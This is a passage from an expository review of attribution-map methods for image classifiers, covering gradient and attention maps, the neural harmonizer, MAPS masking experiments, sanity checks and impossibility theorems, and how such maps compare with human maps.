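*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves in general what the small sine term illustrated earlier: taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in a network's response, and averaging over changed images suppresses it. If the score varies with brightness as $\sin(\omega x)$, the gradient multiplies the size of the variation by $\omega$, and averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. The combined factor is

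$$\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$. A SmoothGrad map therefore emphasises variation at one particular rate, and a noise level that suits one network may not suit another. The decline in the 2025 comparison, which used smoothed gradients, makes the artefact explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Attention maps are harder to reconcile with a simple decline. Fel and colleagues computed attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers into one map, for an ordinary vision transformer. The rollout map correlated 0.393 with the ClickMe maps, while the same network's gradient map reached only 28.7% of the ceiling. If 0.393 is a raw correlation, it amounts to 60% of the ceiling. Even if it is already normalised, it is higher than the best gradient-map score among all 84 networks. A ranking that scored transformers on their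 attention maps could look quite different, though these maps are also coarser and smoother, which may account for some of the advantage.

*Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) has a similar ambiguity. It introduced VITO, a network trained on unlabelled videos, and compared it with other networks based on ResNet-50. VITO had the best ClickMe score, 47.7, but its map came from attention, as did that of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, which scored 41.8. With gradient maps, an ordinary supervised network scored 34.4 and one trained on unlabelled images scored 21.4. These last two differ only in training, so their 13-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the networks than VITO's lead is.

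Linsley, Feng and Serre also compared networks with brains without using attribution maps. They used the activity inside networks to predict how neurons respond in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse. EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Gradient artefacts can't explain these results. However, they also cite studies in which more accurate networks agreed with people's answers more often and made mistakes more like people's.

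The most accurate ImageNet classifiers probably differ more from people than less accurate ones do in which pixels affect their scores, at least when gradients are the measure. This finding is about sensitivity to pixels, not overall similarity to human vision. It also comes from comparing existing networks, so it doesn't show that making a given network more accurate would make it less human-like.

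The claim is also limited to certain kinds of model. The 2025 comparison covers networks that were first trained with CLIP or with DINO, which uses unlabelled images, but all were finally trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Christian and colleagues compared attention in two current vision-language models, Qwen3.5 9B and Molmo 7B-D, with human gaze. None of these studies tests the large commercial models. Outsiders can't compute gradients without a model's weights, but they could run reverse correlation on its answers.

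### Training a network to match people

Fel and colleagues also tried to reverse the decline with a training method they call the neural harmonizer. It rewards a network both for correct answers and for gradient maps that resemble ClickMe maps. Write $g$ for the network's gradient map of a photograph and $\phi$ for the human map. The network learns by minimising

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|_2+L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

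The first term compares the maps in four steps:

1. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, so the network can match the human map roughly without matching every pixel.
2. $z$ subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter.
3. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that are more important than average.
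4. The double bars measure the distance between the two results, and the sum adds up the distances for all sizes.

For example, a map with the values (0, 0, 0, 4) becomes (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) after standardising and (0, 0, 0, 1.73) after setting the negatives to zero. A map with the values (0, 0, 0, 400) gives the same result. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

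Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%. The other three also matched the human maps much better without losing accuracy. These scores come from photographs outside the training set, so the networks hadn't just memorised the maps.

A high score is at least a discovery about the network if its training didn't use human maps. Once the network has been harmonized, or trained to match those maps, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show whether the network now uses the regions people use or has only learned to produce gradients that highlight them.

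A network can do the latter without changing a single answer, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains. A classifier turns its raw scores $f_c$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to the raw score of every class leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each raw score from $\nabla f_c$ to $\nabla f_c+\nabla h$. The classifier that recognises wolves by the snow could therefore acquire an $h$ whose gradient is strongest on the animal's head. Its gradient map would then resemble a human map, even though it would still classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

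There is no evidence that harmonized networks improve their gradient maps without changing their behaviour, and some evidence that their behaviour does change. Fel and colleagues found that these networks also behaved more like people in a timed experiment with partly hidden photographs. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that harmonizing improved predictions of neurons' responses in the inferotemporal cortex. But the transformer's attention rollout score hardly changed, from 0.393 to 0.38, while its gradient score more than doubled. Fel and colleagues suggest that harmonizing changes how the network combines information, not where it directs attention. The scores would be similar if part of the change were only in the gradients.

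One check is to map the difference between two raw scores, such as husky minus wolf, because $h$ cancels there too. Another is to run reverse correlation on the harmonized network's classifications. The snow classifier would assign the same labels to the same noisy images with or without $h$, so its classification image would still show the snow.

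## Showing people only the pixels a model's map picks out

Correlating two maps tests only indirectly whether they pick out the same useful information, and the score depends on blur, sign and resolution. A more direct test is to show people a picture made from the network's map. The researcher ranks the pixels of a photograph by their scores in the map, keeps, say, the top 10%, and paints the rest grey. If people still recognise the object, the pixels that were kept contain enough information for them to identify it.

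This test can show that the selected pixels are enough for recognition, but not that people need them. If people can recognise a husky from either its head or its tail, they will recognise it from the head alone, but they would also recognise it with the head hidden. To find out whether they need the head, the researcher has to hide it and show everything else. With masked pictures, as with bubbles, people may also switch to features they would not use in the whole photograph.

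### Accuracy and consistency

Suppose people glimpse four photographs and choose between two possible answers for each. The table gives the proportion of correct answers for the whole photographs and for two kinds of mask:

| Photograph | Whole | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Bear by a river | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bird in a hedge | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
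| Zebra behind a fence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy is 0.75 with both masks. Mask A keeps the photographs in the same order of difficulty as when they are shown whole, but mask B reverses that order, perhaps because it hides the leaves and the fence. Consistency is the correlation, across photographs, between accuracy on the masked version and accuracy on the whole one. Here the rank correlation is 1 for mask A and −1 for mask B.

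*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of attribution maps based on this distinction. Online observers saw a photograph for 100 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 100, and then picked the matching object from two options. The photographs showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, and the experiments with masks used 40 of these images.

For the simplest mask, the researchers outlined the object by hand and replaced the background with grey. People were right 93% of the time, but consistency was only 0.38.

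The comparison was a bubbles experiment. The researchers made 50 masks, each with 20 soft holes, for every photograph and collected 18 answers to each masked picture, or about 36,000 trials. They turned these answers into an importance map for each photograph, kept the top 5% to 50% of its pixels, and ran roughly another 10,000 trials to measure how well people recognised the results. At the level they highlight, accuracy was 0.83 and consistency 0.56. They conclude that the bubbles maps give a better account of how people recognise the whole photographs than the cut-out objects do.

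The comparison is uneven because the cut-outs left about 9% of the pixels visible and the bubbles pictures about 20%. The study gives these figures as 90.88% and 80%, but those are presumably the shares hidden, since it calls the first "very few pixels" and tested no bubbles pictures above 50%. The difference of 0.18 could also be chance, because a correlation over 40 photographs has a standard error of about 0.11 to 0.14, well above the 0.04 that the study reports.

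Consistency can also be high because some kinds of object are easier to recognise whatever the mask hides, as zebras may be compared with chairs. If half the variation in accuracy came from the kind of object and stayed the same under every mask, consistency would be 0.5 even for a mask that preserved nothing else about which photographs were hard. Correlating accuracy within each kind of object would remove this effect, but it would need more than 40 photographs.

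### One network in place of the person

MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies) is meant to replace the 36,000 trials with a network's attribution maps. The researcher first has to choose a network and an attribution method. Muzellec and colleagues considered 11 networks and 12 methods.

Maps of the same photograph differed far more between saliency methods than between training runs of the same network. The training procedure may partly explain this gap. The researchers started from pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer, so the rest of the network may have been identical in every run.

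To choose a method, they practised on pairs of networks. One network, the reference, supplied the maps. The other, the target, stood in for a person, whose answers a researcher can see but whose map is hidden. They paired each target with the network whose pattern of easy and hard photographs was most similar, and then took four steps:

1. Map the same photographs in both networks with each of the 12 methods, and measure how similar the two maps are.
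2. Mask the photographs with the reference's maps, and give the same masked pictures to both networks.
3. For each method, correlate the two networks' accuracy across the masked pictures.
4. Check whether the methods with the most similar maps in step 1 also have the highest correlations in step 3.

The similarity in step 1 is the average over photographs of

$$\frac{1}{\|A_{\text{reference}}-A_{\text{target}}\|_2+10^{-8}}$$

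where $A$ is a network's map and the double bars measure the distance between the two maps. The tiny constant prevents division by zero.

For ResNet50, paired with VGG19, the correlation in step 4 was 0.70, and the check also succeeded for most other targets. But each result is the best from 12 cut-offs, ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of pixels. With only 12 methods to rank, the best correlation would average about 0.49 by chance if the cut-offs were unrelated. Neighbouring cut-offs give similar pictures, so the effect of chance is smaller than this, but 0.70 is still weaker evidence than the same correlation from a single cut-off chosen in advance.

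Muzellec and colleagues call the similarity in step 1 the "ground truth", but it measures whether two networks' maps are alike, not whether either map is faithful. A method that traced the edges in the photograph without using the networks would give both the same map, so the distance would be zero and the similarity would be 100 million, the highest possible score. Adebayo and colleagues' tests with random weights showed that some real methods behave partly like this. A test of faithfulness would need networks whose rule is known, such as the snow classifier or the network that Borji and Lin trained on marked 8s.

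Step 3 also gave a ranking of the methods. From best to worst, it was:

1. noise-averaged gradients, as in SmoothGrad
2. input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value
3. integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph
4. noise-averaged input × gradient
5. guided backpropagation
6. GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients
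7. plain gradients
8. occlusion, which hides patches
9. feature permutation
10. feature ablation
11. noise-averaged deconvolution
12. deconvolution, an older method that passes a signal back from the output to the pixels and drops negative values

The top-ranked method is the one most closely related to classification images. However, its average correlation was 0.73, and the lowest, deconvolution's, was 0.66. The other ten methods fall within that 0.07 range, so their order could easily change with a different set of photographs.

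### Fifty-six people and ConvNeXt

For the test on people, Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of easy and hard photographs best matched people's. Among their 11 networks, the more accurate ones had patterns closer to people's (correlation 0.90). But ConvNeXt had scored poorly when Fel and colleagues compared gradient maps with human maps, so a network can make errors fairly similar to people's while its gradient map looks unlike a human map.

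The researchers used ConvNeXt's maps from the top- and bottom-ranked methods to mask the 40 photographs held out from all earlier steps, then showed them to 56 people. With the noise-averaged gradient masks, people were still right 84% of the time when only 5% of the pixels were visible. Accuracy and consistency both fell faster with the deconvolution masks. This is the study's cleanest comparison because both sets of maps came from the same network and people saw the same number of pixels with each.

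The cut-out objects, which the study uses as its example of a bad explanation, seem to do about as well as the alternatives when people see a similar number of pixels. With the better masks, consistency was lowest when 10% of the pixels were visible, at 0.40. The cut-outs had a consistency of 0.38 with about 9% visible. The study also reports lower consistency for the bubbles pictures than for the ConvNeXt masks across the levels tested, so the bubbles pictures probably did no better than the cut-outs at this size either.

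The masks from bubbles and from ConvNeXt also differ in layout. The researchers blurred the bubbles maps, which gives compact patches, while gradients tend to pick out scattered pixels. Scattered pixels can trace the outline of a whole bear, and people might recognise the bear from the shape of the mask alone. Filling the visible pixels with a single colour would show how much the shape helps them.

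Most of the study's tests compare six pairs of averages, one pair for each share of visible pixels. The last column of the table gives the p-value that follows from each printed statistic:

| Comparison | Reported result | Implied p-value |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy: ConvNeXt masks against bubbles | Wilcoxon statistic 0, p = 0.016 | 0.016, one-sided |
| People's consistency: ConvNeXt masks against bubbles | t(5) = 1.746, p = 0.07 | 0.07, one-sided |
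| Match with people's answers to whole photographs: ConvNeXt on masked pictures against people on bubbles pictures | t(5) = 0.432, p = 0.684 | 0.68, two-sided |
| The same match for ConvNeXt: best method against worst | t(5) = 1.888, p = 0.009 | 0.06 one-sided, 0.12 two-sided |
| Match with monkeys' answers: best method against worst | t(5) = 2.79, p = 0.019 | 0.019, one-sided |
| Prediction of monkeys' neurons: best method against worst | t(5) = 2.91, p = 0.017 | 0.017, one-sided |

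The t and p-value reported for the fourth result do not match. A p-value of 0.009 would need a t of about 3.5 in a one-sided test or 4.1 in a two-sided one. Either number could be the misprint, but if the t is right, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The revised version of 15 October 2025 repeats both numbers. Muzellec and colleagues list the study as under revision at *Communications Psychology*, so a journal version may show which number is right.

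The consistency advantage over bubbles is not significant either, although the study describes the ConvNeXt masks as "outperforming" bubbles. The third result is that no difference was detected, but a test on six pairs of averages could easily miss a real one. All six tests also treat the shares of visible pixels as independent samples, although they all use the same 40 photographs. Even a correct p-value is therefore weak evidence about whether the result would hold for other photographs. Resampling the photographs would address this problem.

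### Monkeys that never saw a masked picture

Two macaques did the same task with whole photographs. Their accuracy across the 40 photographs correlated 0.79 with people's, and the network closest to the monkeys was a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Muzellec and colleagues masked the photographs with this network's maps and gave the masked versions back to it. When the maps came from noise-averaged gradients rather than deconvolution, the network's accuracy matched the monkeys' better, and its internal activity better predicted how neurons in their inferotemporal cortex had responded to the whole photographs.

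They take this as evidence that the better maps capture visual strategies that monkeys and people share. But the monkeys never saw a masked picture, so the experiment did not test which pixels they use. If a mask left all the network's answers and internal activity unchanged, the network would match the monkeys as well as before, even if the monkeys relied on completely different pixels. The same applies to the comparisons between ConvNeXt's answers to masked pictures and people's answers to whole ones.

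These results are better evidence of faithfulness than of shared strategies. The noise-averaged maps kept more of what the network needed to respond as it did to the whole photograph. Showing the monkeys the masked pictures would test the claim about shared strategies.

### Half a second to spot an animal

Masks can also come from people, so that the comparison doesn't use an attribution map. Fel and colleagues used 200 photographs from the game Clicktionary, half of which contained an animal. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that the game's players identified as important, on a background of scrambled noise. At each level, every photograph showed the same number of pixels. The 199 participants each saw only one version of each photograph and had 550 milliseconds after it appeared to say whether it contained an animal. Networks received the same pictures, and a network's answer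 counted as "animal" if its top class was an animal.

Fel and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. They rescaled the curves first, because people under this time pressure did not reach perfect accuracy. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people, and an ordinary vision transformer used the visible pixels less efficiently than people did. Noisy gradients cannot explain this result, since the experiment did not use gradients, so it supports the decline that the same researchers found with gradient maps.

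BagNet33 came closest to people in this test, but DenseNet121 had come closest in the comparison of gradient maps. BagNet33 classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches, so it may simply be well suited to pictures made of fragments. The curves also measure only accuracy, so a network could have exactly the same curve as people while failing on different photographs.

Newer models can outperform people on masked pictures. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks a rapid recognition task with partly covered photographs. Vision-language models did better than people on the most heavily covered ones, while the accuracy of most vision-only models dropped steeply. Good performance on masked pictures is therefore not in itself a sign that a model is human-like.

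### Segments from gaze, drawings and two attribution methods

Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave people and a network the same masked pictures in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They reused photographs of lighthouses, offices, deserts and other scenes from the group's earlier comparison of human maps with Grad-CAM. For each map, they kept the highest-scoring 5% of the photograph and made the rest black. Two sets of segments came from people, who had either looked deliberately at the relevant area or drawn around it. The other two came from applying Grad-CAM and XRAI to a ResNet-152. XRAI divides the photograph into regions and scores each region with integrated gradients, so it highlights connected areas.

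In the first experiment, 24 new participants read a label such as "desert", then saw a segment and pressed a key to say whether it matched. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds:

| Source of the segment | Single objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaze | 881 | 980 | 1,006 |
| Drawing | 850 | 985 | 974 |
| Grad-CAM | 980 | 938 | 987 |
| XRAI | 962 | 1,210 | 1,141 |

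For single objects, people responded faster to both kinds of human segments than to segments from either attribution method. For indoor scenes and landscapes, people responded more slowly only to XRAI's segments than to the rest.

These times don't match the overlap between the maps. In the earlier study, Grad-CAM overlapped most with people's drawings for single objects and no more than chance for landscapes. Yet people took 130 milliseconds longer with Grad-CAM than with drawings for single objects, and about the same time with both for landscapes. The photographs help explain this. One patch of sand identifies a desert as well as another, so two maps can share almost no pixels and be equally useful. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of the building, which overlaps with a drawing of the whole building but may leave out the most recognisable part.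 The correlation between a human map and a network's map can therefore be low when the maps are equally useful, or high when they differ in an important way.

The task was fairly easy because people already had a label in mind and the wrong labels often came from a different kind of scene. Müller and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the only wrong label for a desert was "wheat field", and a third in which people rated how well each segment depicted its class. Overall, Grad-CAM's segments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while the reverse was true of XRAI's.

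The attribution methods' segments that were easy for people to classify were largely easy for the ResNet-152 too. The network had trouble with Grad-CAM's object segments, which is a reason to doubt the map, because those pixels were supposed to explain the network's decision. The unfamiliar black surround may be part of the cause. But results for the network and for people differed strikingly on the human segments, so an area that is informative to people isn't necessarily informative to the network.

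People also do not always know which parts of a photograph others need to recognise it. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Zhang and colleagues asked one group to rank the pieces of a photograph by importance, then revealed the pieces in that order to a second group. The second group needed fewer pieces to recognise the scene when the order came from a network's attribution map instead. The first group had put the main object first and left out the surroundings, while the network's map included more of the context that people use to recognise a scene.

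## What agreement with people shows about an attribution map

If people can misjudge which parts of a photograph other people need, they may be even worse judges of which parts a network needs. Yet a benchmark that scores attribution maps against human maps treats the human map as the right answer. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The human map shows which parts of the image people use.
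2. The network uses the same parts as people do.
3. A faithful attribution map shows which parts the network uses.

If these premises hold, a faithful attribution map must match the human map, within measurement error, so we can reject a map that doesn't. But a match isn't enough to show that a map is faithful, because a method could ignore the network and still produce a matching map by highlighting whatever stands out in the photograph.

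Reverse correlation gives much stronger support than clicks, outlines or gaze do for the premise that the human map shows what people use. The premise that a faithful attribution map shows what the network uses is true by definition. The argument also assumes that the network uses what people use, and a better human map cannot make that true.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network that probably uses different evidence than people do. They pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network classified 97% of them as the matching animal. A person would use the animal to tell birds from dogs, so a faithful map of this network should disagree with the person's map.

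Of the 15 attribution methods tested, 13 produced maps with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to a mask that covered only the background, where identical images score 1. In a study with 54 people, most of those who saw maps from a network that relied on the background said the maps did not highlight what they had expected. Their disagreement with the maps was useful because it pointed to the fault, but some of them still recommended the network for sale.

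In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that the 97% doesn't show that the network ignored the animals. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A better test would be to show the network a bird on bamboo and see which answer it gives.

Vision-language models may also use different parts of an image than people do. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that answered a question correctly while its map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had looked at the players. The evidence that the model used the lines is the attribution map, so blurring the lines would be a useful check. *Saliency-R1* (2026) includes a check of this kind. It trained a vision-language model with a reward for well-placed saliency maps, then added noise to either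 the foreground or the background of test images. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was in the foreground, and less when it was in the background. This is direct evidence that the trained model relied more on the foreground than the original did, and it doesn't depend on any map being right.

### What a match does to the odds

An attribution map can be faithful or unfaithful, and the network can be human-like or not. Suppose that a researcher knows neither and considers all four combinations equally likely. The unlike network relies on the background, and the unfaithful method traces the edges in the photograph, which often lie on the animal. With invented probabilities of a match, 1,000 such cases would turn out like this:

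| Map | Network relies on | Cases | Probability of a match | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | the animal, as people do | 250 | 0.9 | 225 |
| Faithful | the background | 250 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Edge-tracing | the animal, as people do | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Edge-tracing | the background | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |

Of the 550 maps that match the human map, 250 are faithful. A match therefore lowers the probability that the map is faithful from 0.50 to

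$$\frac{250}{550}\approx 0.45$$

A mismatch raises it to 250/450, or 0.56. On these numbers, a benchmark that rewards matches would favour the wrong method.

The result depends on what the researcher already knows about the network. If the network is known to rely on the animal, only the 225 and one group of 150 remain, and a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 225/375, or 0.60. If it is known to rely on the background, a match lowers the probability to 25/175, or 0.14. A match leaves the probability unchanged when the network has a 62.5% chance of being human-like, and lowers it when that chance is smaller.

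The same match is better evidence about the network than about the map. It raises the probability that the network is human-like from 0.50 to 375/550, or about 0.68.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

These results depend heavily on how often an unfaithful map matches. If unfaithful maps were random speckle that matched only 5% of the time, a match would raise the probability of faithfulness to 0.91, even without any knowledge of the network. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether real attribution methods can produce human-looking maps that have little to do with what the network learned.

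Some attribution maps can agree with people without depending on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

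"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test in which networks were trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, and it does no better than guessing on new digits. Its gradient maps differed greatly from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation, however, still highlighted most of the digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

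The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no network at all. A very small network shows how edges can get into a map. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. If $a$ is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

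In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some values of $a$ are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient changes there. This happens even if the weights $w$ are random.

Guided backpropagation also matched human maps best in Langlois and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different networks, so this doesn't directly show that the benchmark rewards unfaithful maps. But it is close to the invented case, because the method that best matched people was one whose output had barely changed when a network lost everything it had learned.

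Results from weight randomization tests need careful interpretation. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that recognises crop diseases. When only the final classifier was randomized, Grad-CAM's maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad's had 0.75. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomized too. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. But a random classifier on top of trained layers may still respond most strongly to the same spots on a leaf, in which case a faithful map would look similar before and after. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a related finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the image survives when randomization starts from the final layer.

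The conclusion can also depend on which similarity score is used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions before and after full randomization, which suggests little change, but the rank correlation between patches was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what would be expected by chance. Scores can easily disagree like this when maps are smooth and have no negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three regions in opposite orders.

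Passing both tests is also weak evidence. A method that used the network's weights to generate random speckle would explain nothing, but it would pass both tests because its map would change whenever the weights did.

### Convincing people and describing the network

A high benchmark score may show only that a map is plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as convincing to people. They give two reasons for keeping human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. First, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. Second, regions marked by people show what the model should have used, which doesn't help explain the model's errors. They list Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark among studies that don't specify whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues agree that a good match with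 people is evidence only of plausibility.

Explanations can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

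In practice, plausibility and faithfulness may go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them for explanations written by language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. The sample was small. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, so the correlation may reflect differences in model size. It doesn't show that, of two explanations from the same model, the more convincing one is more faithful.

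*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a case where the tidier map was less accurate. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted closely around the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the background. When the researchers showed the network only the area that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97% on average. They concluded that the network used the whole hand and that the broader maps described it better. Part of the fall may be due to the network having fewer pixels to work with.

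Tests that leave people out also have faults. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, notes that different faithfulness scores often rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that beat leading methods on existing scores. So rejecting human maps as the standard doesn't settle what should replace them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using one counterexample to call a method unfaithful. Every explanation is a summary that loses information, so a critic will always find a case where it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular kind of model, task or input.

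### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Some failures go beyond isolated counterexamples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which shares out the output among the inputs. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

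$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X_{\text{baseline}})]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, it gives each pixel the attribution that pixel would get from its own function alone.

Attributions that meet these requirements can be identical for two networks that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Let the input be a single pixel with brightness 0.5, and let the baseline be 0. The first network's output equals the brightness. The second's rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls to 0.5 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Both outputs increase by 0.5 between the baseline and the actual brightness, so completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 0.5 in both networks. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first output and lowers the second. Plain gradients, which don't satisfy completeness,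 are +1 for the first network and −1 for the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of pixels. Choose any attribution for a pixel, and any way for the output to respond to small changes in it, and some network combines the two. The network only has to be flexible enough to represent simple functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary networks can do, and the baseline has to lie outside the range of small changes. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a network has. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of being right when the network has one behaviour or the other. For every possible decision rule,

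$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

If two networks have identical attribution maps, their match scores against a human map are also identical, even when the same pixel pushes their answers in opposite directions. Comparing the attribution maps with a human map therefore can't reveal that difference.

The theorem concerns worst-case networks, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. They asked whether an attribution could predict if brightening a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. These questions were hard because each concerned a single pixel, mostly changed by up to 10% of its range,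 which may barely affect the output. The results are weaker evidence about whether a map can find an important region, such as a dog's head.

Their remedy is to query the network repeatedly, as reverse correlation does. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. If it can, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five queries have at least a $1-0.6^5$, or 92%, chance. For ten pixels that may act together, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to raise the chance above 90%.

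Later work drops one or both requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and builds attributions from very simple functions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear. The theorem doesn't apply to these methods, but that alone doesn't make them reliable.

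In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit and checked the proof by computer. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each network, stay the same when the network is retrained, and rank every feature without ties. Their experiments focus on decision-tree models, but the result could also matter for images. For example, the two eyes in a face look alike and nearly always appear together, so one training run might produce a network that relies on the left eye and another one that relies on the right. Faithful maps of these networks would rank the eyes in opposite orders, so a human map couldn't agree with both. Averaging the maps of many retrained networks gives a stable tie, but the average may not describe any of those networks, just as a map pooled over people may not describe any one person.

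### The same lines, used differently

Even when an attribution map is faithful to the network, its agreement with a human map shows only that the person and the network use the same part of the image. They may use it in different ways.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) studied how people and a ResNet-50 recognize closed outlines. Each image contained an outline of three to nine straight lines, either closed or with a gap, and a few shorter lines scattered around it. People picked the image with the closed outline 88% of the time, and the ResNet-50, which was trained on the task, classified 99.95% of images correctly. Vision scientists think that people recognize a closed outline by joining the lines into a whole shape.

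The network was apparently doing something else. It handled curved outlines and outlines made of more lines, but it did little better than guessing when the lines changed width or colour. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

Funke and colleagues then trained a BagNet, whose patches of 33 by 33 pixels are too small to contain a whole outline. It still got nearly 90% right. It could use short lines with a loose end as a clue, since these nearly always belonged to an open outline and the scattered pieces were made of longer lines. When the researchers added scattered pieces with short lines, the BagNet failed but the ResNet-50 didn't, so the ResNet-50 wasn't relying heavily on that clue either.

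The background is plain grey, so all three observers must use the lines. Their maps could therefore overlap strongly even though one joins the lines into a shape, one looks for loose ends and one does something still unknown. Changing the colour of the lines revealed a difference that a map of important regions could easily miss.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found a similar difference with images designed to fool networks. A network classified one image, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. When people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, their choices often agreed with the network's. The researchers then offered labels that fitted the curve equally well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing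 would give 25%.

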